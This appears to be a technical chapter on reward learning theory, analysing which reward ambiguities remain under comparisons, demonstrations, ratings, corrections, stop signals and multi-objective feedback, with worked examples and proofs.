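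This is the classical method of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who showed that preferences between lotteries determine a utility function up to a positive multiple and an added constant. Skalse and colleagues show that the corresponding ambiguity in the reward is positive scaling and k-initial shaping. However, the person has to weigh probabilities correctly, which is harder than picking the better of two recordings.

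### Ranking every conceivable trajectory

Noiseless comparisons between trajectories can reveal as much about the reward as comparisons between lotteries over trajectories, if they cover enough trajectories. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that if γ is at least 0.5 and two rewards put all conceivable trajectories in the same order, then the return under one is a positive multiple of the return under the other, plus a constant. A conceivable trajectory is any infinite sequence of states and actions, even one that the transition probabilities rule out.

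Trajectory comparisons determine the reward up to positive scaling and k-initial shaping. Since conceivable trajectories can start in any state, the shaping potential must be the same in every state, so the shaping adds one constant to every reward.

This is consistent with the gamble example, where the order leaves c almost free, because that example stops after one outcome. Suppose instead that a trajectory could be any endless sequence of the three outcomes, with γ = 0.5. If c = 0.4, repeating the safe outcome forever returns 0.4 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …) = 0.8, and so does repeating the sequence bad, good, good, bad. A noiseless labeller would therefore report a tie, but would prefer the safe sequence if c were 0.6.

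Here the timing of the outcomes can be varied in the same way as the probabilities in a lottery. When γ is at least 0.5, sequences of good and bad outcomes can produce every return from 0 to 1/(1 − γ), so for any c between 0 and 1, some sequence has the same return as the safe one.

The original gamble example has only three possible returns, and the gaps between them can change without changing their order. Skalse and Abate make the same point about tree-shaped environments that give no reward after the last branch. They consider the order over all conceivable trajectories more relevant because a reward fitted to the possible trajectories of one environment may lead to different behaviour in another. That is a good reason for a designer who writes down a reward. But a learner needs people to supply the comparisons, so the theorem applies to the gamble example only if people also rank trajectories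 that leave a terminal outcome and continue.

Skalse and Abate leave open whether γ has to be at least 0.5, but the same endless sequences with γ = 0.1 show that the condition cannot simply be dropped. All later rewards together are then worth at most 0.11, so the first step at which two sequences differ determines which is better, both for c = 0.4 and for c = 0.6. The two rewards therefore give the same ranking of all sequences, yet neither is a scaled and shifted copy of the other. In practice, γ is usually 0.9 or more.

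Even a complete order over trajectories does not reveal a person's attitude to risk. Someone who prefers a certain return of 5 to a 50% chance of 11 ranks 11 above 5 and 5 above 0, and so does someone who prefers the gamble. Comparisons between lotteries would distinguish these two people. But Skalse and Abate show that, for γ of at least 0.5, no ordinary reward reproduces the standard risk-averse utility functions over all conceivable trajectories, so a learner that fits an ordinary reward cannot represent the cautious person correctly.

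### When people judge decisions instead of outcomes

The models so far assume that people add up the rewards they see. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that this omits much of what people care about. In their example, one car races towards a wall but has not hit it yet, and another escapes a crash with a scrape. The first has the higher sum of rewards so far, but most people would probably prefer the second.

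Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a segment, their term for a fragment, by how far its actions fall short of optimal ones. They add up the shortfall ζ(s, a) of each action and call the sum the segment's regret, which is different from the loss from following a learned policy. Their model applies Boltzmann noise to the difference in regret between two segments.

In the gamble example, gambling has a shortfall of 0 whether it ends well or badly, and playing safe has a shortfall of 0.1. With β = 1, a person who follows this model prefers a gamble that ended badly to the safe outcome 52.5% of the time. Under the summed-reward model, that rate would be 40.1%.

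Knox and colleagues prove that preferences of this kind identify the set of optimal policies, with or without noise. Segments whose actions are all optimal have a total shortfall of zero, and all others have a positive total. The optimal segments therefore tie for first place in the ranking, and the learner can identify the optimal actions in every state. This requires only the order of the segments, so even a noiseless labeller who judges decisions reveals whether taking the gamble is optimal.

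Such a labeller reveals less about outcomes, though. With Boltzmann noise and a known β, the learner can work out the shortfall of every action from the choice frequencies, as it can from a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, so the same ambiguity remains and it cannot tell g from b. If people judge outcomes instead, Boltzmann-noisy comparisons reveal both gaps. The same choices between the same pairs can therefore carry different information, depending on what people are judging.

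### Where summed rewards fail

Knox and colleagues prove that the summed-reward model does not always identify the optimal policies. One of their counterexamples is a gamble much like the one here, with a safe reward of 0 and an even chance of winning 11 or losing 10. Noiseless comparisons would be the same if the prize were 9, but the gamble would then be worse than the safe option.

Short segments can cause the same failure without any chance events. Suppose an agent can quit at once, for a reward of −10, or take a detour of two steps worth −4 each. Without discounting, the detour totals −8, so it is better than quitting. A noiseless labeller who compares only single transitions says that each detour step is better than quitting and that the two steps are equally good. The labeller would give the same answers if each step were worth −6, but then the detour would total −12 and quitting would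 be better.

Boltzmann noise does not solve this problem. The frequencies show that a detour step is worth 6 more than quitting, but this is also true if the rewards are −9 and −15, in which case the detour totals −18 and the agent should quit. More generally, adding a constant to every reward does not affect comparisons between segments of equal length when there is no discounting, but it changes the difference in total reward between routes with different numbers of steps. Potential shaping cannot produce this shift because it changes the totals of all routes from the same start by the same amount.

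The effect can be severe in tasks that end when the agent reaches a goal. If each step has a reward of -1, the agent should reach the goal quickly. Adding 2 to every reward makes each step worth +1, so the agent should avoid the goal forever. Knox and colleagues report that the summed-reward model performed catastrophically in their grid worlds until they added a workaround. Comparing a whole detour with ending the episode early would avoid the problem, so the finding doesn't contradict the results of Skalse and colleagues, which cover full trajectories and fragments of any length.

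Comparisons of single transitions also give no information about the discount factor, γ. Suppose an agent can have a reward of 1 now or a reward of 2 three steps later. Waiting is better only if 2γ³ exceeds 1, which requires γ above about 0.79. But people who compare the two rewards in isolation prefer the 2 equally strongly whatever γ is. Skalse and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming the learner knows γ. Shortfalls depend on γ even for a single action, and the theorem about judging decisions holds when the learner has to infer γ.

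Knox and colleagues tested the two models on online workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants learned to steer a delivery van around a grid, with rewards expressed in dollars, and then compared pairs of short segments. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants. The model based on shortfalls predicted these preferences better and generally led to better policies, even though the researchers had run a second round of data collection solely to help the summed-reward model.

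This is decent evidence that people consider more than the rewards in a segment. We can infer little from it about the gamble example, because the van's movements involved no chance. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or its outcome, depending on their training and the interface. Their model also assumes that people recognise optimal actions, which is less plausible where they lack expertise.

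### More than one objective

A single reward cannot express every way of balancing several goals. Skalse and Abate prove that if a ranking of policies depends only on their expected returns under several rewards, a single reward can reproduce that ranking only if it is equivalent to ranking by a weighted sum of those returns. For example, a single reward cannot rank policies by their lowest expected return across those rewards, unless the same reward always gives the lowest return.

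When objectives conflict, people may not want to choose between two trajectories. Participants in the delivery experiment could answer "can't tell", and Knox and colleagues excluded those answers. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) treat such answers as data in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*. Their labeller can prefer either trajectory, call them equally good, or call them incomparable. They focus on labellers who see a conflict between objectives, not those confused by the question.

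Drago and colleagues assume that each trajectory has a separate utility for each objective and that the learner knows how many objectives there are. In their model, the chance of a clear preference depends on the total difference in utility, and the chance of an "incomparable" response grows with how unevenly this total is spread over the objectives. They prove that if utilities are linear in known features, the learner can use unlimited and sufficiently varied comparisons to recover the total difference in utility between any two trajectories, but not the individual objectives.

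Suppose that one car journey beats another by 3 on speed and loses by 1 on safety, for a total difference of 2. The learner cannot distinguish this pair, (3, −1), from (−1, 3), where the speed and safety values are swapped. If it doesn't know how sensitive the labeller is to conflict, it also cannot rule out (1.5, 0.5), because a sensitive labeller facing a small conflict gives the same answers as a tolerant labeller facing a large one. The first journey would then be better on both speed and safety, so the learner cannot even conclude from the labels that it is less safe.

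With two objectives, the only ambiguities are which objective is which and the scale of the conflict between them. With three or more, if the true objectives conflict at all, a continuous family of rotations can also mix them without changing the answer to any comparison.

This ambiguity is harmless if the aim is to maximize the sum of the objectives, because the sum of the learned utilities always has the same optimal policies as the sum of the true ones. It can matter if someone wants a different balance. For two objectives, Drago and colleagues show that every policy optimal for some weighting of the learned objectives is also optimal for some weighting of the true ones, but a user who asks for more weight on speed may get more weight on safety. For three objectives, weightings close to equal still give policies that no other policy can improve on for one objective without doing worse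 on another. For less equal weightings, this guarantee is only approximate, and some of the policies may be noticeably worse than an available alternative on all three objectives.

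## What do ratings, corrections and stop signals leave undetermined?

In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) proposed a common model for many kinds of feedback, which they call reward-rational choice. It treats each piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options. A grounding function ψ maps every option to a trajectory, or to a probability distribution over trajectories, and the person chooses with Boltzmann noise:

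P(option c) is proportional to exp(β E[G(ψ(c))]).

As β grows without limit, this becomes a constraint: the chosen option has at least as high an expected return as every other option.

In a comparison, the options are the two trajectories themselves. In a correction, they are the robot's own trajectory and an improved version of it. A person supervising a robot with an off switch can press the switch or do nothing. Doing nothing counts as choosing the trajectory the robot was about to complete. Pressing the switch counts as choosing the same trajectory up to that moment, followed by standing still. Nobody shows the person these options, so the learner has to assume them, and Jeon and colleagues warn that it may infer the wrong reward if it assumes the wrong set.

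Ratings fit this model less well. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) describes a rating as a choice of score and maps every score to the trajectory being rated. Every score then has the same return, so the formula above would make all scores equally likely whatever the reward. Metz and colleagues instead require the return to equal the score, which is an extra assumption about how people use the scale.

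### Ratings depend on the rater's scale

If scores equal returns, then the scores of all full trajectories determine the reward up to zero-initial shaping and masking of unreachable transitions, as Skalse and colleagues prove. The proof is the same as for Boltzmann comparisons of full trajectories, with k = 0.

The remaining ambiguity is about when the reward arrives. Suppose a robot takes two steps, into a corridor and then out of an exit, and the return is 0.9 with γ = 0.9. The rewards for the two steps could be 0 and 1, or 0.9 and 0. A potential of 1 in the corridor turns the first pair into the second. This ambiguity cannot change which policy is optimal, and it doesn't arise in the gamble example, which ends after one step.

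The learner may know less about the scale. The table shows what remains ambiguous in each case, for noiseless scores of full trajectories.

| What the learner knows about the scale | Remaining ambiguity | Gamble example |
|---|---|---|
| Scores equal returns | Zero-initial shaping, masking of unreachable transitions | g = 1, b = 0, c = 0.4 |
| The unit, but not the zero | k-initial shaping, masking of unreachable transitions | g − c = 0.6 and c − b = 0.4 |
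| Only that the scores are evenly spaced | k-initial shaping, positive scaling, masking of unreachable transitions | g − c is 1.5 times c − b |
| Only that higher is better | At least k-initial shaping, positive scaling and masking of unreachable transitions | g > c > b |

The last three rows have the same ambiguity as Boltzmann comparisons, lotteries and noiseless comparisons of full trajectories, respectively. The ambiguity can change the decision only in the last row. Suppose a rater gives the good outcome 10, the safe one 7 and the bad one 2. A learner that assumes the rating points are evenly spaced values the gamble at 6, chooses the safe outcome and has a regret of 0.1.

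Not knowing which rating corresponds to zero reward is more dangerous when people rate segments of equal length. The learned reward for every step can then be off by the same constant, which can make an agent avoid its goal, as can also happen with comparisons of such segments. For example, Metz and colleagues fit the summed reward of segments of up to 50 steps to scores from 1 to 10. If every step has a true reward of −1, even a segment with the lowest score is fitted with a positive average reward per step.

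Rounding also loses information. Metz and colleagues simulate ratings by dividing the range of returns into ten equal-width bins. In the gamble example, a learner that knows the bins finds that g is at least 0.9, b is below 0.1 and c is between 0.4 and 0.5. These ranges include g = 0.9, b = 0 and c = 0.49, for which the safe option is better. Repeating the ratings doesn't help if the rater never makes mistakes.

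Random errors in rating can recover information about the return that is lost when it is rounded to a grade. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard statistical model called the ordered logit, in which the rater perceives the return G with some random error and reports the grade whose range contains the perceived value. If κ is the upper limit of a grade, the log-odds of that grade or a lower one are κ − G. Subtracting these log-odds for two trajectories cancels κ and leaves the difference in return.

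Two grades are enough to recover the differences in return. Suppose a rater gives a thumbs-down when the perceived return is below 0.5. The good outcome gets a thumbs-down 37.8% of the time, the safe one 52.5% and the bad one 62.2%. The log-odds of a thumbs-down are −0.5, 0.1 and 0.5. Subtracting them gives g − c = 0.6 and c − b = 0.4, and the learner doesn't need to know the limit of 0.5 because it cancels. With unlimited data, Baur and colleagues' model gives cardinal information, although they say that ratings give only ordinal information. Their claim is true of noiseless ratings on an unknown scale.

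This calculation works only if the limit is the same for every trajectory. Jeon and colleagues cite evidence that people praise and punish relative to what they expected, so they model punishment as a preference for the expected trajectory. If people expect 0.5 from the gamble and 0.4 from the safe option, then with β = 1 they praise the good outcome 62.2% of the time, the bad one 37.8% and the safe one 50%. The safe outcome always matches expectations, so people would praise it half the time for any value of c. The learner can therefore infer that g − b = 1, but not whether to gamble. A demonstration provides roughly the opposite information, since it reveals whether to gamble but not which outcome is better.

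### Corrections leave one offset per start state

A correction compares two trajectories with the same start state. Under Boltzmann noise, the learner can infer the difference in return between any two such trajectories, but it can't compare returns across start states. If rewards R and R′ both fit the data, their returns G and G′ satisfy G − G′ = k(s₀) for all trajectories from a given start state s₀, where the constant k(s₀) can vary between start states.

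The earlier argument for comparisons still applies with k(s₀) in place of k, so R′ is again R plus potential shaping on every reachable transition. The potential Φ(s) is the difference between the returns under R and R′ from s onwards. Paths to s from different start states give the same Φ(s), because those returns do not depend on how the robot reached s. Conversely, shaping shifts all returns from s₀ by the same amount, so corrections cannot reveal it.

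Corrections therefore determine the reward up to potential shaping and masking of unreachable transitions. With corrections, unlike with comparisons, the potential can differ between start states. If a robot starts some days in the kitchen and others in the garage, corrections do not show which days are worth more. This does not affect the choice of policy, because the robot does not choose where it starts, but it would matter to an owner who used the learned reward to decide where to put the robot. The gamble example has only one start state, so corrections reveal the same two gaps as comparisons of full trajectories.

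These results assume that people can correct a trajectory in any way they like. Jeon and colleagues, however, map a push on a robot arm to a smooth deformation of the planned path that keeps both end points fixed. Such corrections cannot show which destination a person prefers. The three outcomes in the gamble example are different destinations, so pushes would reveal nothing about the person's preferences among them.

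A person can also correct the learner by naming a better action. The person is then comparing Q-values, so the feedback again cannot rule out S′-redistribution. In the gamble example, the learner finds that the gamble has an advantage of 0.1, but not which outcome is good.

### Stops can be about the future or the past

In Jeon and colleagues' model, a person stops the robot because standing still looks better than what comes next. Suppose people can stop it before it moves, and standing still is worth 0 in the gamble example. With β = 1, someone who can foresee the outcome stops the robot 26.9% of the time before the good outcome, 40.1% before the safe one and 50% before the bad one. The log-odds of letting it continue are therefore 1, 0.4 and 0, which exactly equal the three outcomes' rewards.

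If people cannot foresee how the gamble will end, they stop it 37.8% of the time. The learner then finds only the two Q-values, 0.5 and 0.4, which do not separate g from b.

Baur and colleagues instead assume that people stop a robot after it has made too many bad decisions. The probability of a stop at step τ, if none has happened yet, is

1 − exp(−λ Σₜ ρ^(τ−t) ζ(sₜ, aₜ)),

where the sum runs over the steps so far. The shortfall ζ measures how bad each action was, λ sets how strict the person is, and ρ gives less weight to older mistakes if it is below 1.

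If λ and ρ are known, the learner can calculate every shortfall in the reachable states from the stop frequencies. The reward is then ambiguous up to potential shaping, S′-redistribution and masking of unreachable transitions, as it is with trajectories from a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator. If λ is unknown, the learner also cannot determine the scale of the reward. With λ = 1, people never stop the gamble, even when it ends badly, and they stop the safe option 9.5% of the time.

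### Ranking the feedback types

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, compare demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and stops for people who never make mistakes. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s, a) = w·x(s, a), so the learner only has to find the weights w. If X(ξ) is the discounted sum of the features along a trajectory ξ, its return is w·X(ξ). A preference for A over B then gives the constraint

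w·[X(A) − X(B)] ≥ 0.

The feasible set contains the weights that satisfy every constraint, and Larian and colleagues measure its volume among weight vectors of length at most 1. Assuming that the reward uses only a few features rules out most potential shaping, so these volumes mainly measure other kinds of ambiguity.

In a small grid world with two kinds of cell, demonstrations left the smallest feasible region for the same number of queries, followed by comparisons, corrections and stops. This order held for every number of queries tested from 1 to 20. A demonstration gives a constraint for every alternative action in every state it visits, while each of the others gives only one. However, comparing feedback types by number of queries favours demonstrations if they take people longer to provide.

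With unlimited queries, comparisons leave the smallest region undetermined, followed by corrections, demonstrations and stops. Larian and colleagues write that comparisons overtake demonstrations as the query budget grows, but within 20 queries comparisons only come close. Jeon and colleagues found a similar pattern when they let a learner choose the feedback type with the highest expected information gain. In their environments, demonstrations were best early on and comparisons were better later.

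Larian and colleagues support the unlimited-data ranking with three propositions. The feasible region for comparisons is strictly inside, and has a smaller volume than, the region for:

- demonstrations (Proposition 1)
- corrections (Proposition 2)
- stops (Proposition 3).

The argument is that the other feedback types are special cases of comparisons. A demonstration is a comparison of an optimal trajectory with others from the same start, a correction is a comparison of any two trajectories from the same start, and a stop is a comparison of a halted trajectory with its continuation. By the same reasoning, the region for corrections lies inside those for demonstrations and stops, if the robot can stand still.

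The definitions need some repair for this to work. As written, the regions for corrections and stops constrain every pair of trajectories, including pairs that the true reward ranks the other way. Corrections would then force all trajectories from the same start to have equal returns. The definition for comparisons ignores ties but needs to include them, because two tied optimal demonstrations show that their returns are equal. The argument for demonstrations can also fail in random environments, where an optimal action may turn out badly.

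### When comparisons are strictly better

Even with these repairs, "strictly" needs an assumption. Suppose an environment has only two trajectories, both from the same start, and one is better. Comparisons, corrections and demonstrations then all give the same single constraint, so they have the same feasible region. If the worse trajectory continues the better one past a possible stop, stops give that region too.

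Larian and colleagues state the missing assumption in their appendix. For each of the other feedback types, there must be some comparison whose answer does not follow from that type's constraints, and the weights that give the wrong answer must take up some volume in its feasible region. This nearly assumes the conclusion, since adding that comparison shrinks the region. The propositions therefore show that comparisons are never worse in this setting, but one has to check each environment to see whether they are better.

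A feedback type can determine the order of two trajectories that it never compares directly, so finding such a pair does not show that their order is undetermined. Suppose the reward depends on only one feature, and three trajectories from the same start have feature totals of 3, 2 and 1. A demonstration of the first shows that the feature's weight is not negative, so the second is at least as good as the third.

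For stops, Larian and colleagues also prove that each constraint involves only features on the robot's own trajectory. The halted and continued trajectories are identical up to the stop at step t, so those features cancel. The difference between their totals is

[γᵗ⁺¹/(1 − γ)] x(sₜ, aₜ) − Σⱼ γʲ x(sⱼ, aⱼ),

where the sum runs over the steps after t. The first term comes from standing still forever and the second from the path the robot would have taken. If that path crosses only white cells, stopping the robot there reveals nothing about grey ones.

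This does not by itself prove Proposition 3, because stops on different trajectories can cover different features. In a grid with two kinds of cell, even a single trajectory can include both. A proof still requires a comparison that all possible stops together leave undetermined.

A smaller feasible region also doesn't guarantee a better policy. When Larian and colleagues chose queries at random in grids with lava, stops led to lower regret than comparisons. The simulated stops mostly came just before the robot entered the lava, while two random trajectories rarely differed in how much lava they touched.

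## When does a second feedback type remove ambiguity?

A learner that receives two types of feedback can keep only the rewards that fit both. Call the data sources f₁ and f₂. Together they form one source that maps each reward R to the pair (f₁(R), f₂(R)). Two rewards R and R′ give the same pair exactly when f₁(R) = f₁(R′) and f₂(R) = f₂(R′). The rewards that fit both sources are therefore the intersection of the sets that fit each one.

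If f₁ ≤ f₂, a learner with unlimited data from f₁ could work out what f₂ would show, so f₁ subsumes f₂ and adding f₂ removes no ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues prove in their Theorem 4.1 that when neither source subsumes the other, the pair is strictly less ambiguous than each source alone. If two rewards give the same pair of outputs, they also give the same f₁ output, so the pair is never more ambiguous than f₁. Because f₁ does not subsume f₂, some rewards R₁ and R₂ have f₁(R₁) = f₁(R₂) but f₂(R₁) ≠ f₂(R₂), so the pair distinguishes two rewards that f₁ does not. Swapping f₁ and f₂ gives the same result for f₂.

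A smaller set of rewards is not necessarily more useful. For any task h, such as finding an optimal policy, there are three possibilities:

- One source already suffices, so f₁ ≤ h or f₂ ≤ h. The other source may rule out many rewards, but they would all have given the same result.
- Neither source suffices alone, but the pair does.
- Even the pair does not suffice, because some of the remaining rewards still give different results.

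### When comparisons already contain the demonstrations

When people compare full trajectories with Boltzmann noise, unlimited data lets the learner determine the reward up to k-initial shaping and masking of unreachable transitions. Trajectories from a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator leave more ambiguity, since they determine the reward only up to any potential shaping, S′-redistribution and the same masking. Two rewards that produce the same comparisons therefore always produce the same demonstrations, so adding demonstrations to unlimited comparisons removes no further ambiguity.

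In the gamble example, a learner that knows the two gaps from comparisons, g − c = 0.6 and c − b = 0.4, can predict that a demonstrator with β = 1 will gamble 52.5% of the time. From the demonstrations alone, a learner can infer only the gamble's advantage of 0.1, which is not enough to recover the two gaps.

The prediction assumes the learner knows both p and the demonstrator's β. If the learner knew only one, the demonstrations would reveal the other, which is information about the environment or the demonstrator, not the reward.

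The learner also needs to know β for the comparisons. If it doesn't, it can infer from the log-odds of 0.6 and 0.4 only that one gap is 1.5 times the other. Demonstrations from someone with a known β of 1 then supply the scale, since they show that the gamble's advantage is 0.1 and therefore that g − b = 1. The two sources together are strictly less ambiguous than either alone. But the comparisons alone already show that the gamble is the better choice, and scaling the rewards doesn't change that.

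Redundant feedback can still help when data are limited. About 1,600 demonstrated choices or 1,700 comparisons are enough to estimate the gamble's advantage with a standard error of 0.05. A learner that has both can average the two estimates to reduce the standard error to about 0.035.

### When comparisons need a demonstration

If the comparisons are noiseless, the learner finds out only that g > c > b. It helps to put the safe outcome on a scale from bad to good:

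x = (c − b)/(g − b).

The comparisons show that x is between 0 and 1. A maximally supportive optimal demonstrator always gambles, which reveals that (g + b)/2 > c. This means x is below 0.5 if g > b and above 0.5 if b > g, but the demonstration alone does not show which holds. With both sources, the learner can conclude that x is between 0 and 0.5. The true value is 0.4.

Comparisons and demonstrations can each distinguish rewards that the other cannot. The rewards with c = 0.4 and c = 0.6 give the same comparisons but different demonstrations. Swapping the values of the good and bad outcomes changes the comparisons but not the demonstration.

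Repeating the noiseless comparisons cannot replace the demonstration. The gamble ends in a better trajectory than the safe one half the time and a worse one the other half. To know whether the gamble is better on average, the learner needs to know how much better and how much worse those trajectories are, but the comparisons only give their order. Skalse and colleagues give the same reason for excluding noiseless comparisons from the sources that are enough to find an optimal policy.

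In a deterministic environment, a complete ordering of the full trajectories is enough to find the best action in any reachable state. The learner can take all the trajectories that arrive there by the same path and choose the next action on the best one. Noiseless comparisons therefore subsume optimal demonstrations in such environments, where Proposition 1 of Larian and colleagues is best supported. With random outcomes, a single comparison could still replace the demonstration, but people would have to compare the gamble itself with the safe option before knowing how the gamble ends.

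Theorem 4.1 guarantees only that the pair is better for some true rewards. If the safe outcome were worth −0.5, the comparisons would show that it is worse than both outcomes of the gamble. The learner would then know that the gamble is better, and the demonstration would add no information.

### One pair, three kinds of task

The demonstration alone is enough to choose the gamble, so the comparisons are unnecessary for this task. To see the other possibilities, we can add a third option that always gives an outcome worth 0.2. The comparisons then rank the outcomes, from best to worst, as good, safe, third, bad. The demonstration shows that the gamble beats both other options.

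| Task | Demonstration alone | Noiseless comparisons alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the best option | Yes | No | Yes |
| Identify the best outcome | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rank the three options | No | No | Yes |
| Rank all policies, including random ones | No | No | No |

Ranking the three options requires both the demonstration and the comparisons, because the demonstration does not show whether the safe option is better than the third, and the comparisons do not show where the gamble ranks. Someone might need this ranking to choose a fallback when an option is unavailable.

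Even together, the two sources don't determine how every random policy ranks. A policy that takes the gamble half the time and the third option half the time has an expected return of 0.35, less than the 0.4 from playing safe. If the safe outcome were worth 0.3, the comparisons and the demonstration would be the same, but the random policy would be better.

Skalse proves in his doctoral thesis that optimal demonstrations generally don't determine the ranking of policies, except in the simplest case of a single state with two actions. He argues by counting. With three actions in one state, there are only seven possible sets of optimal actions but infinitely many ways to rank the policies. The learner can still rank all policies in some cases, such as when two of the three actions tie for best, because a policy's value then depends only on how often it takes the third.

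Combining the two sources matters more if the demonstrator might not show every optimal action. The zero reward then fits the demonstrations, but the comparisons rule it out because they show that the outcomes differ in value. Neither source alone determines which option is better, but together they imply that x is above 0 and at most 0.5. The gamble is strictly better for every value in this range except 0.5, where the two options tie.

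### Recovering the exact reward

Skalse and colleagues identify Q-values and whole-episode returns as sources with complementary ambiguity. A learner might get Q-values from a supervisor who scores each decision before seeing its outcome, and returns from one who scores completed attempts. Q-values determine the reward only up to S′-redistribution, while returns determine it only up to zero-initial shaping and masking of unreachable transitions.

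No kind of change is on both lists, but this does not prove that the intersection contains only one reward, since the same change can be an instance of two kinds. To find the intersection, suppose that R and R′ both fit all the data. Since they give the same returns, some potential Φ satisfies

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on every reachable transition. Since they also give the same Q-values, each action has the same expected reward under R and R′. Taking the expectation over next states therefore gives

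γE[Φ(s′)] = Φ(s)

for every reachable state s and every action. Let M be the largest absolute value of Φ in any reachable state. In the state where Φ has this size, M = γ|E[Φ(s′)]|. The possible next states are also reachable, so the right-hand side is at most γM. Since γ is less than 1, M must be zero. So Φ is zero in every reachable state, and R′ equals R on every reachable transition.

The proof does not use the fact that Φ is zero in the start states, so it also works if Boltzmann comparisons of full trajectories, or unrestricted corrections, replace the returns. In his thesis, Skalse proves the closely related result that a transformation that is both potential shaping and S′-redistribution leaves the reward unchanged.

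For example, suppose a robot gets a reward of 0 for entering a corridor, then has an equal chance of an outcome worth 1 and one worth 0. With γ = 0.9, the returns are 0.9 and 0. These returns also fit a reward of 0.9t for entering and outcomes worth 1 − t and −t, for any number t. The Q-values are 0.45 at the start and 0.5 in the corridor. They imply that entering is worth 0 and that the two outcomes add up to 1, but they don't determine what each outcome is worth. Only t = 0 fits both the returns and the Q-values, so together they determine all three rewards.

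Together, the Q-values and returns reveal as much as any feedback could about the reachable part of the environment, but either source alone is enough to choose an optimal policy there. The Q-values determine the expected reward of every action, which is all the learner needs to find an optimal policy. The returns leave ambiguity only about shaping and unreachable transitions, neither of which affects what the agent should do from the start. Adding the second source rules out infinitely many rewards, but they all lead to the same policies.

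The two sources complement each other only if the reward can depend on the next state. Skalse and colleagues note that otherwise the Q-function determines the reward by itself. In the gamble example, ruling out that dependence would mean assuming that the person doesn't care how the gamble ends.

### Which rewards rank all policies alike?

Skalse proves in his thesis that, in environments where every state is reachable, two rewards rank all policies identically if and only if some combination of potential shaping, S′-redistribution and positive scaling turns one into the other. This theorem helps us judge how often a second feedback source can matter.

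One direction holds because none of these changes can alter the order of policies by expected return J. Shaping adds the same constant to J for every policy, S′-redistribution doesn't change J, and scaling multiplies it by a positive number.

The other direction uses a policy's occupancy, the list of the expected discounted number of times the policy makes each transition. J is the sum of each entry times the reward for that transition, so it is a linear function of the occupancy. With n states and k actions, the occupancies of all policies fill a solid region in a flat space of n(k − 1) dimensions. Two linear functions that rank all points in such a region the same way can differ only by a positive factor and an added constant. So if two rewards rank all policies the same way, scaling one by a positive factor and shaping it with a potential that is constant across the start states makes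 their expected returns equal for every policy.

The only reward changes that preserve every policy's expected return are S′-redistribution, potential shaping with an average start-state potential of zero, and combinations of the two. We can show this by counting dimensions. A reward function has n²k entries, one for each transition. Fixing every policy's return imposes n(k − 1) + 1 independent conditions, which leaves n²k − n(k − 1) − 1 free dimensions. S′-redistribution accounts for nk(n − 1) of these, and potential shaping accounts for another n − 1. The two overlap only in the zero change, so together they account for all the free dimensions.

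This theorem covers most of the sources discussed so far: returns, Boltzmann comparisons of full trajectories, comparisons of lotteries, unrestricted corrections and Boltzmann-rational demonstrations. In its idealised form, each leaves the reward ambiguous only up to these changes when every state is reachable. If a learner has unlimited data from any one of them, no second source can alter its ranking of policies in that environment.

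### How much is left to remove?

Skalse and colleagues conclude that most data sources seem to have similar kinds of ambiguity in a fixed environment. They call this unfortunate because it limits what a learner can gain by combining sources. In his thesis, Skalse finds that the main objects used to model demonstrators form a single chain, ordered by how much information they carry about the reward. Q-values come first, followed by Boltzmann-rational and maximum-causal-entropy policies, the ranking of all policies, and finally the set of optimal actions. For any two sources in the chain, one provides all the information about the reward that the other does. For example, if a learner already has unlimited data from a Boltzmann-rational expert, adding data from a perfect expert reveals nothing new about the reward.

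Skalse considers the ambiguity of the two noisy demonstrator models unproblematic, as long as the demonstrator model is correct and the learned reward is used only in the environment where it was inferred. The ranking theorem supports this view. It also supports the broader view that ambiguity is mostly harmless in a fixed environment, but only for sources that reveal the size of differences in return and cover all the necessary trajectories. Real feedback often doesn't do both.

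In the earlier example, an agent chooses between quitting for a reward of −10 and taking a detour of two steps worth −4 each, without discounting. Boltzmann comparisons of single steps determine these three rewards only up to a shared additive constant s. The detour's total includes s twice and quitting's includes it once, so the detour's advantage is 2 + s, and the learner can't tell whether this is positive.

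A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 1 would take the detour 88.1% of the time, which gives log-odds of 2, so 2 + s = 2 and s = 0. The two sources together determine all three rewards, even though this environment is deterministic. The demonstrations alone show that the detour is better, but not how its total reward is divided between the two steps.

In both this example and the gamble example, the demonstration shows how the value of individual outcomes or steps relates to the value of a decision, which the comparisons alone do not show. A demonstration is therefore a natural addition when comparisons are noiseless or cover only short fragments. Adding comparisons to demonstrations is less useful if the only aim is to choose a policy and the demonstrations already reveal which actions are optimal. In that case, with unlimited data and a correct model, comparisons are worth adding only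 if the reward will also be used for something else.

### Tasks that need more than the best policy

A learned reward can have the right optimal policy and still lead training in the wrong direction, which matters if the algorithm may stop before it finds an optimal policy. This follows from a result in Skalse's doctoral thesis, which calls two rewards unhackable if no change of policy can raise the expected return under one while lowering it under the other. The thesis proves that two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies alike or one of them gives every policy the same value.

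This can happen in the example with three options. Suppose the learner learns a reward of 0.3 for the safe outcome, and an algorithm starts from the policy of always playing safe. Switching to an equal mix of the gamble and the third option raises the learned return from 0.3 to 0.35 but lowers the true return from 0.4 to 0.35. An algorithm that reached the optimal policy would choose the gamble and do no harm.

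Other tasks need the scale of the reward. Suppose taking the gamble uses up resources worth 0.15. This is more than the gamble's advantage of 0.1, but a learner that has doubled all the rewards will calculate an advantage of 0.2 and wrongly conclude that the gamble is worthwhile. Boltzmann comparisons with a known β can prevent this mistake because they determine the scale, which noiseless comparisons of lotteries don't.

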